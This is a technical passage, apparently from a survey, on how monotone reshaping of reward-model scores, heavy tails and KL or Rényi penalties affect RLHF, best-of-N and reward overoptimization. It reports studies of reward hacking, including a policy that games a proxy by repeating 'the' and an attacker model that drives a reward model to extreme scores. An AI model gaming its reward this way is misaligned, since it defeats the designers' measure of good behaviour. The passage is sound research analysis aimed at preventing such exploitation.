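| D | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 4.49 | 0.994 |

D is four times A, and the formula divides the reward by β, so multiplying β by four as well leaves the policy unchanged. D with β = 1 therefore gives the policy in A's row, and A with β = 0.0625 gives the policy in D's row. As β falls from infinity to zero, both rewards take the policy through the same sequence, from the reference policy to one that always gives the excellent answer, so they trace the same curve of reward against KL. The gap between 0.136 and 0.987 comes from how β was set, and a designer can remove it by retuning β. Replacing A with D without retuning β gives a policy almost eight times as far from the reference.

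Changing the penalty's strength cannot make training on B or C produce the same policies as training on A, except at the endpoints. At every strength in between, the log odds of the fair answer against the poor one rise by a fixed fraction of the rise for the excellent answer: half under A, a tenth under B and nine tenths under C. If A is the true reward, training on A gives the highest average reward possible at each KL, because a policy with the same KL and a higher average would score higher on the objective that A's policy already maximizes. B's policy averages 0.484 at 0.85 nats, compared with 0.555 for A's policy at the same KL. C's policy averages 0.498 at 0.74 nats, compared with 0.531 for A's.

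On one prompt, two rewards therefore trace the same sequence exactly when they have the same policy order. With several prompts, training can also go wrong if the reward model scales its scores differently on different prompts. Suppose two prompts both have the three answers above, and the reward model scores one at twice A and the other at half A. The ranking of policies on each prompt is unchanged. But at β = 0.25 the policy moves 2.31 nats on the first prompt and 0.15 on the second, and gives the excellent answer with probability 0.577 and 0.043 respectively. That may be what the designer wants if the first prompt really matters four times as much. If the difference is an accident of how the reward model learned, training changes the policy mostly on an arbitrary prompt.

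The form of the penalty also changes the effect of the spacing between rewards. Some methods penalize KL(π_ref‖π), with the policies in the opposite order. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this has the same solution as the usual penalty with a transformed reward, −β ln(Z* − r) plus a constant, where Z* is a number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The transformation keeps the answers in order but stretches the top of the scale. For reward A at β = 0.25, the probability of an excellent answer is 0.657 instead of 0.136. Changing the penalty has the same effect as moving the fair answer's reward from halfway up the range to about an eighth of the way up, which makes A behave much like B.

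### Best-of-N uses only the ranking

A designer can also use best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Because this choice depends only on how the reward ranks the answers, a strictly increasing transformation of the reward doesn't change it.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, work out the exact probabilities for answers with distinct rewards. An answer y wins when all N draws are y or worse, but not all are worse. If F(y) is the probability that a single draw is worse than y, this happens with probability (F(y) + π_ref(y))^N − F(y)^N. For N = 4 in the example:

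- poor: 0.6⁴ = 0.130
- fair: 0.99⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.831
- excellent: 1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039

These are the results under A, B, C and D alike.

The usual expression for the distance from the reference policy is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with a natural logarithm. It assumes that no two answers tie and that each one has a negligible probability, as if answers formed a continuum. In that case an answer's quantile u, the share of reference answers that score no higher, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, show that best-of-N then multiplies the reference density by N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, log N + (N − 1)E[log u]. For the best of N draws, E[log u] is −1/N, which gives the expression.

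The three-answer example violates both assumptions, because repeated draws of the same answer are common. The true KL at N = 4 is 0.484 nats, while the expression gives 0.636. The expression can overestimate the KL but never underestimate it, because attaching a random tie-breaker to every answer would satisfy the assumptions, and merging the versions of an answer back together can only reduce the divergence. The error can be large. At N = 1,000 the expression gives 5.91 nats, but no policy in the example can be more than 4.61 nats from the reference. Balashankar and colleagues consider the approximation reasonably tight for long answers, each of which is very unlikely.

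The factor u^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1) log u), so under the same assumptions, best-of-N is also a tilted policy, with log u as the reward and a penalty weight of 1/(N − 1). It generally differs from the policy tilted by r. In the example, best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.455 under A, and the policy tilted by r has an average of 0.468 at the same KL.

Amini and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-N, so that it needs one draw instead of N. Like best-of-N, their objective is unaffected by monotone transformations of the reward. They tested it by steering a small model, GPT-2, towards positive film reviews. On both of the quality-against-KL frontiers they plotted for trained models, half the points came from their method and the rest from three others, including ordinary KL-penalized training.

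### What perfect accuracy guarantees

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks the way the true reward does, ties included. If it ranks every pair correctly, the draw with the highest proxy reward is also the draw with the highest true reward. No other rule for choosing among the same N answers can do better on any set of draws, so none can do better on average. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore optimal for best-of-N at every N. It is not necessarily optimal for KL-penalized training, as B and C show. (Razin and colleagues prove that it can also make gradient training extremely slow.)

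Near-perfect accuracy guarantees much less than perfect accuracy does. Suppose a proxy's only mistake is to rank fair answers above excellent ones. Only 0.78% of pairs drawn from the reference policy contain one fair and one excellent answer, so the proxy ranks more than 99% of pairs correctly. At N = 4, the mistake lowers the average true reward from 0.455 to 0.440. As N grows, the policy converges to always giving the fair answer, and its average true reward approaches 0.5 instead of the 1 it would approach with the correct ranking.

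How much this matters in theory depends on what one measures. Huang and colleagues earlier assumed that the proxy is close to the true reward in squared error, and found best-of-N suboptimal for expected true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that multiplying a reward by a constant changes its squared error but not what best-of-N selects. They measure the proxy by how often it misjudges pairs of reference answers, and the outcome by win rate, the probability that the policy's answer beats one from the reference policy. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal. This result depends heavily on the change of measure. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error gives no guarantee about expected true reward, and they agree that too large an N still leads to overoptimization.

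### Bending the reward with a log-sigmoid

Under a KL penalty, someone has to choose the spacing between rewards, and a reward model's raw output gives just one of many possible spacings. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) study which monotone transformation of the reward is best in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Under this assumption, how often people disagree shows how far apart two answers' rewards are, not just which is higher. Skalse and colleagues note that this depends heavily on the noise in people's choices having exactly the assumed form. Even then, comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave a constant for each prompt undetermined, because it cancels in r(y) − r(y′).

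Wang and colleagues start from a goal, which is to sample answers from the reference policy conditional on their being good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each reference probability by the probability that the answer is good. They allow a power of 1/β to adjust the strength. The tilted policy does the same thing when the reward is the logarithm of that probability. If "good" means that a person would prefer the answer to some reference answer with reward r_ref, the transformed reward is

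u(y) = ln σ(r(y) − r_ref).

The transformed reward is almost a straight line well below r_ref and flattens above it. With β = 1 and two answers that beat the reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart. If it can't, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

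Subtracting r_ref, or centring, is essential before applying a curved transformation, because the tilted policy for the transformed reward depends on the reward's undetermined constant, while the policy for the raw reward does not. Suppose reward D, learned from preference data, has values of 0, 2 and 4. D + 10 and D − 10 fit the data equally well. Without centring, at β = 0.25, the log-sigmoid of D + 10 is so flat that the excellent answer stays at its reference probability of 0.010. For D − 10, the log-sigmoid is nearly linear, and the probability is 0.987, the same as under untransformed D. If we first subtract the fair answer's reward, both versions give 0.197.

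For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards on each prompt, estimated from 64 samples per prompt. For harmlessness, they based it on variations of "I can't answer that". They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard gradient method, over a range of penalty weights. Two other models judged the answers. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one at every KL distance and under both judges. Because the comparison holds KL fixed, a change of scale alone cannot explain the result. Raw rewards also encouraged the model to format answers as lists and to tell users to consult a professional, and the transformation reduced both shortcuts.

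The separate effects of the two steps fit the theory well. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, because it only subtracts a constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than using the raw reward.

With two reward models, reshaping the rewards matters even for best-of-N, because it changes how their sum ranks answers. An answer that is good with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness has about the same sum of raw rewards as one with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the transformed rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and the balanced answer's product is 1.8 times as large. In best-of-N tests with up to 191 draws, the transformed sum more often produced answers that improved on the reference policy in both respects.

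### Calibrating rewards to quantiles

A designer can also use only the ranking of the reward model's scores and ignore the gaps between them. Balashankar and colleagues replace each reward with the probability that the answer beats a fresh draw from the reference policy on the same prompt, counting a tie as half a win. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the original reward leaves this calibrated reward unchanged. In the example, A, B, C and D all become 0.3 for poor, 0.795 for fair and 0.995 for excellent. At β = 0.25, all four then lead to the same policy, which gives poor, fair and excellent answers probabilities of 0.167, 0.788 and 0.045.

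The spacing between rewards now comes from the reference policy. Excellent is only 0.2 above fair because few reference answers lie between them. Under reward B, an excellent answer is worth ten fair ones, and calibration removes that ratio. A policy's average calibrated reward equals its win rate against the reference policy, so the calibrated reward is the right one to train on if the designer cares about win rate. A designer who cares about rare, large improvements loses the part of the reward that expresses them.

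Calibration also evens out differences between prompts. When Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts, the relation between score and rank varied a lot from prompt to prompt. After calibration, and under the continuum assumption, every prompt has the same reward distribution, so the penalized policy moves the same distance from the reference model on each. At β = 0.1, that distance is 1.30 nats and the win rate is 90%. Best-of-9 has the same win rate at 1.31 nats, which illustrates why it is considered nearly optimal in win rate for a given distance.

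Balashankar and colleagues estimated the quantiles from 100 reference answers per prompt. That was enough to keep every estimate within 0.14 of the true value with 95% probability, but too few to separate answers within the top 1%. They trained another PaLM 2 model with PPO and used a larger one to judge the results. Calibration alone gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched them on summarization.

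The best spacing between rewards depends on how people will use the model, so they then transformed the calibrated reward to suit each use. If users will run best-of-4 on the trained policy, its best answers matter more than its typical ones. A steeply rising transformation, e^(10u), raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization over the best competing method. To resist an attacker who draws several answers and keeps the most harmful, they used −e^(−10u), which spreads out the rewards of the worst answers most, and gained up to 5%.

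In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) use quantile rewards to train a model toward the tilted policy by regression. The formula for that policy gives a target probability for every answer, but it includes Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. Z is hard to estimate because rare high scores dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. With quantile rewards, Z is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1) on every prompt, so it doesn't have to be estimated. On LeetCode programming problems, their method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average share of passed tests from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. The two methods differ in their training loss as well as their reward, so the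 result does not isolate the effect of calibration.

### Reshaped rewards at a fixed penalty weight

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several transformations. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts, always with a penalty weight of 0.005. Their own proposal is σ(r − r_ref), the probability, under the reward model, that the policy's answer is better than a reference answer. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model after one pass through the data.

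| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid, centred | 70.8% |

The two linear rescalings both preserve the policy order, apart from the drift in their running statistics, yet the policy trained with one collapsed and the policy trained with the other won two thirds of its comparisons. The difference is probably due to scale, since a fixed penalty is much larger relative to rewards squeezed into a range of 1 than to rewards with a standard deviation of 1. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 on the raw reward also improved the win rate. Most of the sigmoid's advantage over the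 raw reward may therefore come from its small range, and only the last few points from its shape. Testing this would require a comparison at equal KL, like the one Wang and colleagues made. Because the runs here weren't compared that way, the log-sigmoid's poor results don't contradict theirs.

Fu and colleagues give a different explanation. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and large rewards make its predictions unstable. In further tests, the sigmoid helped less with an algorithm that has no critic, which suggests that some of the benefit does not come from the tilted policy. The sigmoid also made little difference on Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not collapse under the raw reward. Where it did help, it mainly kept the policy good for longer and barely raised the win rate of the best checkpoint.

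## Extreme scores and the limits of a KL penalty

The tilted policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so it exists only if exp(r/β) has a finite average under the reference policy. If very high scores are rare enough, this average is finite, at least for large β. Otherwise, it is infinite for every β, and the penalized objective has no maximum. A change to the reward can cause this even if it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

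### Light and heavy tails

Let P(t) be the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores above t. The reward has a heavy tail if P(t) falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(at) P(t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. Otherwise its tail is light. The table compares a normal distribution, which has a light tail, with the power law P(t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, which has a heavy tail. Both have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87.

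| Score above | Normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 125 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 × 10²² | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10²⁸¹¹ | 1 in 1,000,000 |

On a single prompt, two rewards with the same policy order differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, so either both have heavy tails or neither does. Rewards that share only an answer ranking can have different kinds of tail. For example, if r is normally distributed, its tail is light, but e^r ranks the answers identically and has a heavy tail.

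### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how a policy can take advantage of a heavy tail. Pick a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of the answers that score above t from P(t) to c/t, where c is a constant, and scale down all the other answers to make room. The answers above the threshold score more than t, so they add more than (c/t) × t = c to the average reward, however high the threshold is. The KL divergence from the reference policy is about

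(c/t) ln((c/t)/P(t)),

which is the new probability of those answers times the logarithm of the factor by which it rose.

The next table applies this to the power law with c = 10, assuming the true reward averages 0.205 for ordinary answers and is 0 for answers above the threshold.

| Threshold | Probability before | Probability after | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
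| Reference policy | – | – | 1.5 | 0.205 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 16.5 | 0.203 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 16.5 | 0.205 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.000001 | 16.5 | 0.205 | 0.00003 |

The average proxy reward rises elevenfold in every row, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the new probability falls slightly more slowly than 1/t, for instance as 1/t^0.8, the average proxy reward grows without limit and the KL divergence still goes to zero.

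This works because ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy. For a normal distribution, it grows as t². Giving a 1% probability to answers that score above 1,000 would then require a KL divergence of about 6,600 nats instead of 0.15. Raising the mean of normally distributed scores by m requires at least m²/(2σ²) nats, where σ is the standard deviation, so a policy 0.15 nats from the reference can raise the mean by at most 0.48. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that for any tail no heavier than a normal one, the gain is at most of order √KL, whatever algorithm is used. With exponential tails, the limit is proportional to KL.

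### What the theorems guarantee

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They first generalize the construction above, showing that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy has an average reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. They then extend this result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed but the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence can have an enormous proxy reward and a true reward no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

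None of this requires the error to be independent of the true reward, but the reassuring result for light tails does. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the penalized solution grows without limit as β goes to zero. This is because exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so when V and X are independent, the tilt raises V exactly as it would if there were no error. The tails must fall faster than every exponential, or the tilted policy stops existing once β is small. If V and X are normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1, four fifths of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward.

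Weaker assumptions, such as an error that averages zero at every value of the true reward V, do not guarantee that average true reward grows without limit as selection for the proxy score gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is a standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Answers with very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from the middle band, so selecting for ever higher scores never takes the average true reward past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because within the band a higher V still helps an answer reach a high score.) They suspect that similar dependence between the error and V explains why true reward usually rises and then falls even with light-tailed reward models.

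The first theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to drive up both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which allows the true reward to rise too. They worry more about training that holds KL at a target. In a rough model, a policy trained this way can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the error, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy loses very little of it by giving up quality to make the exploits more extreme.

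Selecting answers by score can fail in a similar way. Under somewhat stronger conditions, including that the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward of answers scoring above t falls back to the average for all answers as t rises. In simulations of best-of-N with N up to 65,536, true reward rose steadily when the error was normal. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then declined, usually from an N of about 100 or 1,000. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose much above zero. These failures happen because the errors put answers in the wrong order. Giving a correctly ordered proxy a heavier tail would not change which answer best-of-N picks.

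### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

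Because sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, they also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method built for attacking language models. The best input they report scored only about 2.2, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. That is far less reward per nat than in the first row of the power-law table.

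The evidence favours light tails within the range measured. But the construction uses answers with a probability of one in a billion, and 16,000 samples give little information about answers that rare. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. They also measured the reward, while the theorems concern the error. A light-tailed reward could be the sum of a heavy-tailed error and another heavy-tailed part, though they consider this unusual.

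### Same ranking, heavier tail

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Generalization for RLHF and SGLD*, made the tail heavy on purpose. They standardized a reward model's scores and replaced each score r with

sign(r) |r|^κ, with κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10.

This transformation keeps every answer in the same rank. With κ = 8, scores of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 become 0.004, 1, 256 and 6,561. If the original scores are normal, the probability of a transformed score above t falls roughly as exp(−t^(2/κ)/2), so the tail is heavy when κ is above 2.

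The transformation changes the order of mixed policies, so this tests rewards that rank answers the same way but rank policies differently. Suppose three answers score 1, 2 and 3. Under the original reward, a policy that mixes the best and worst answers must give the best one more than half the time to beat always giving the middle one. Under the transformed reward with κ = 8, 4% of the time is enough. As with rewards B and C, an exact optimizer with a KL penalty would respond to such a change even without a heavy tail.

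Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, as the policy and first fine-tuned it on conversations. The proxy was a reward model with half a billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. A stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, stood in for the true reward and was not used in training. They trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt, and used four answers per prompt. Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps with β = 1, and they tested the policy on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps.

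With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference. The stand-in for true reward rose at first and then collapsed, and the divergence between the two was clearer at higher κ. Changing the proxy reward without changing its ranking therefore substantially altered the result of training.

It is less clear that the tail was responsible. If the original scores are standard normal, their eighth powers have a standard deviation of about 1,400, so a penalty with β = 1 becomes more than a thousand times weaker relative to the reward. GRPO in its original form removes this difference by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation. But with four answers per group, no standardized score can exceed about 1.7, so a single huge score can't dominate an update in the way the theorem suggests. A run with κ = 1 and a penalty weak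 enough to let the policy move equally far would help separate the effect of the tail from the effect of distance.

Zhang and colleagues' check on the tail also has a gap. They average e^(tr) over sampled scores and report values at t = −0.4, where the transformed reward's average is 3.2 million times the original's. But a negative t gives most weight to very low scores, and the theorem concerns very high ones. The slope they report implies that transformed scores near −47 dominate the average, and these correspond to original scores of only about −1.6. The figures confirm that κ = 8 stretches the scale enormously, but they don't cover the extreme answers in the theorem.

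### A penalty on large probability ratios

Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy is to replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(π‖π_ref) = ln(Σ π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α goes to 1. For larger α, it gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. For the three policies in the power-law table, the order-2 divergence rises with the threshold, from 11.5 to 16.1 to 20.7 nats, while KL falls towards zero. Under a fixed limit on order-2 divergence, the best policy reweights answers in proportion to how far their reward exceeds some cutoff. Under a KL limit, the weights are exponential in the reward.

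To describe the tail, Zhang and colleagues use an exponent θ, with P(t) falling at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) up to a constant factor, for some scale K. A θ of 2 describes a normal tail, and anything below 1 allows a heavy one. They prove that

average reward under π − average reward under π_ref ≤ C(2^(1/θ) (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the spread of the rewards and c depends only on α and θ. The right-hand side is finite whenever D_α is, so a Rényi budget rules out unlimited growth in the proxy reward. KL offers no such protection when θ is below 1. Adapting one of their examples, consider a policy that returns the best of n answers with probability a/ln n, for a fixed a, and an ordinary answer otherwise. Its KL divergence stays below a for every n, but with suitable heavy-tailed rewards its average reward grows at least as fast as (ln n)^(1/θ − 1).

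The bound is very loose in practice. With κ = 8, θ is 1/4, and at α = 2 the theorem's constants allow a gain of about 12 million times C even for a policy that has not changed at all. The bound also applies only to the proxy reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude from a related bound that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, because its proxy reward can't grow faster than a power of ln N. But in Kwa and colleagues' simulations, the true reward under best-of-N still fell.

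In training, the stand-in for true reward was much more stable under the Rényi penalties than under KL, and it typically rose before levelling off for every α from 2 to 10. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test with a different source of heavy tails, zero-mean random noise added to the reward. This control is closer to a comparison of rewards that rank policies the same way. If each scoring draws fresh noise, the noise doesn't change any answer's expected reward or any policy's expected return. True reward again rose and levelled off at all four noise levels. But these runs used only Rényi penalties, with α from 2 to 10, so they can't show whether heavy-tailed noise defeats a KL penalty, although the paper's main text reports the same instability under KL.

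Zhang and colleagues also produced extreme scores without transforming the reward. They trained a small model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, including nonsensical ones. Under a KL penalty, scores from the attacked reward model kept rising, while scores from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both sets of scores rose and then levelled off. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may therefore still give extreme scores to inputs that training can find.

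### What a ceiling changes

Clipping the reward at a maximum removes the tail. If the reward's values span a range B, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to B√(KL/2), so a policy with almost no KL divergence can gain very little. Formally, the theorem doesn't apply to any real reward model even without clipping, because there are only finitely many texts below a given length, so their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

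In practice, the effect of a ceiling on the reward depends on its height. If we clip the power-law reward at 1,000, the policy in the first row of the table still averages 11.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference. If we clip it at 5, no policy that close to the reference can raise the average reward by more than 1.1. The height also matters for the exact solution under a KL penalty. A group of answers with a combined probability of one in a billion gets most of the tilted policy's probability once their scores exceed the others by more than about β ln(10⁹), or 21β. With β = 1, this can happen under a ceiling of 1,000 but not under a ceiling of 5.

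Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO on a reward that could reach very high values. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how many times an answer contained the word "the". The error had a maximum because answers were limited to 256 tokens. The training adjusted the KL penalty to target a KL of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

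Tests on an ordinary reward model also favour a low, fixed ceiling. Fu and colleagues found that capping rewards at a fixed value, such as 5, reduced reward hacking in PPO, and that lower caps helped more. The clipping method in their main comparison may have failed because it tied its ceiling to the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores. But a fixed ceiling isn't always enough. One of their bounded rewards was a sigmoid shifted so that it stayed nearly flat at first and then rose abruptly. The policy trained on it made slow progress and later began to exploit the reward model.

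A bounded proxy can still favour the wrong answers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, assume proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which leaves no tail at all, and prove that true reward under best-of-N can still rise to a peak and then fall. Suppose an answer is good only if its score is between 0.5 and 0.9. Best-of-N then gives a good answer with probability 0.9^N − 0.5^N, which is 0.40 for one draw, 0.60 for three and 0.35 for ten. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, observed this pattern with rewards scaled to between 0 and 1. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of best-of-N typically rose and then fell as N grew to 1,024. (They use "heavy tail" in a different sense, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum.)

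Clipping also gives every answer above the ceiling the same reward, so the ranking among those answers is lost. Whether this does harm depends on whether the extreme scores were real. Researchers routinely clip rewards in Atari games to between −1 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues cite this as a case where reshaping rewards can be harmless. Their example of a harmful case is a stock-trading agent. Financial returns do have heavy tails, and an agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

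## Gradient training on a fixed budget

KL-penalized training would reach the tilted policy if it ran indefinitely. Real runs stop after a set number of passes through the prompts, often only a few, so the result depends on how fast and in what direction training moves the policy. Both depend on the gaps between rewards.

### How training moves a score

Suppose again that the model has an adjustable score θ(y) for each answer y to a single prompt, and gives that answer with probability

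π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z)).

A small increase in θ(y) raises π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers the probability of every other answer z at the rate π(y)π(z). Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on the expected return:

∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y)r(y) − π(y) Σ π(z)r(z) = π(y)(r(y) − J).

Gradient ascent changes an answer's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. This is true even when the gradient is exact, so a rare answer's score changes little at each step, however good the answer is.

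The table gives each reward's variance in the three-answer example and how fast the average of A rises at the start of training, taking A as the true reward.

| Reward | Reward variance | Initial rise in A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.065 | 0.028 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.196 | 0.051 |

Reward variance, the average squared advantage Σ π(y)(r(y) − J)², limits the length of the gradient. The gradient's squared length is Σ π(y)²(r(y) − J)², which can't exceed the reward variance because no probability exceeds 1. C has the largest variance because its rewards for the two common answers, poor and fair, are furthest apart. B has the smallest because 99% of the reference policy's answers score either 0 or 0.1.

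At first, C is the best of the three rewards to train on, even if the designer cares about A, because training on C raises the average of A 1.8 times as fast as training on A does. But C's push on the fair answer is about 33 times as strong as its push on the excellent one.

### The same example on three budgets

Training time is the sum of the learning rates over many small steps, so 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 make 10 units. The next table gives the average of A after training on each reward with exact gradients and no KL penalty. Training starts from the reference policy, where the average is 0.205.

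| Training time | Trained on A | Trained on B | Trained on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

After 10 units of training time, the policy trained on reward C is ahead and the one trained on B is far behind. After about 98 units, the policy trained on B gives the excellent answer 90% of the time, while those trained on A and C give the fair answer almost every time. Reaching the same 90% takes about 740 units with A, a quarter as long with D, and about 33,000 units with C.

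The delay under A and C occurs because the update to each answer's score is multiplied by that answer's probability. The fair answer starts out 39 times as likely as the excellent one, so its score rises much faster, even though its advantage is smaller. As the fair answer's probability rises, the excellent answer's falls, to about 0.3% under A and 0.03% under C. By then nearly every sampled answer has the same reward, so the reward variance is close to zero and the gradient has almost vanished. The excellent answer's probability still rises relative to the fair one's, but extremely slowly. Under B, the average reward passes the fair answer's reward of 0.1 after about 48 units. From then on, the fair answer has a negative advantage, and its score falls.

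While the excellent answer is rare, the delay is roughly proportional to r(fair)/(r(excellent) − r(fair))² and inversely proportional to the square of the excellent answer's initial probability. Raising the fair answer's reward from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore multiplies the delay by about 45, and halving the excellent answer's initial probability multiplies it by about four.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

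Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the link between reward variance and speed. Their first theorem covers language models that write an answer one token at a time, with rewards between −1 and 1, and it holds with or without a KL penalty. It concerns the time training needs to raise the average of any reward, including the true one, by a chosen amount. This time is at least proportional to

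(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3),

with the variance measured under the starting policy.

When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. The proof needs this step because a small gradient at the start would not be enough on its own.

The theorem gives a minimum training time, and the actual time can be much longer. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum only tenfold. But dividing every reward by 31.6, which cuts the variance that much, makes training without a KL penalty take 31.6 times as long. The minimum also shrinks as the maximum answer length grows and as the network's outputs become more sensitive to its parameters. The theorem therefore describes how training time depends on variance, but it is of little use for predicting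 how long a particular run will take.

Reward variance depends on the gaps between rewards, while accuracy depends only on their order. Razin and colleagues use this to show that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow. In their construction, the accurate model ranks all answers correctly but places their rewards within a band of width 1/T, so the true reward takes time at least proportional to T to rise by a chosen amount. A second reward model gives the highest reward to one good answer and gets almost every other comparison wrong. Training on it achieves the same increase in time at most proportional to the inverse of that answer's initial probability.

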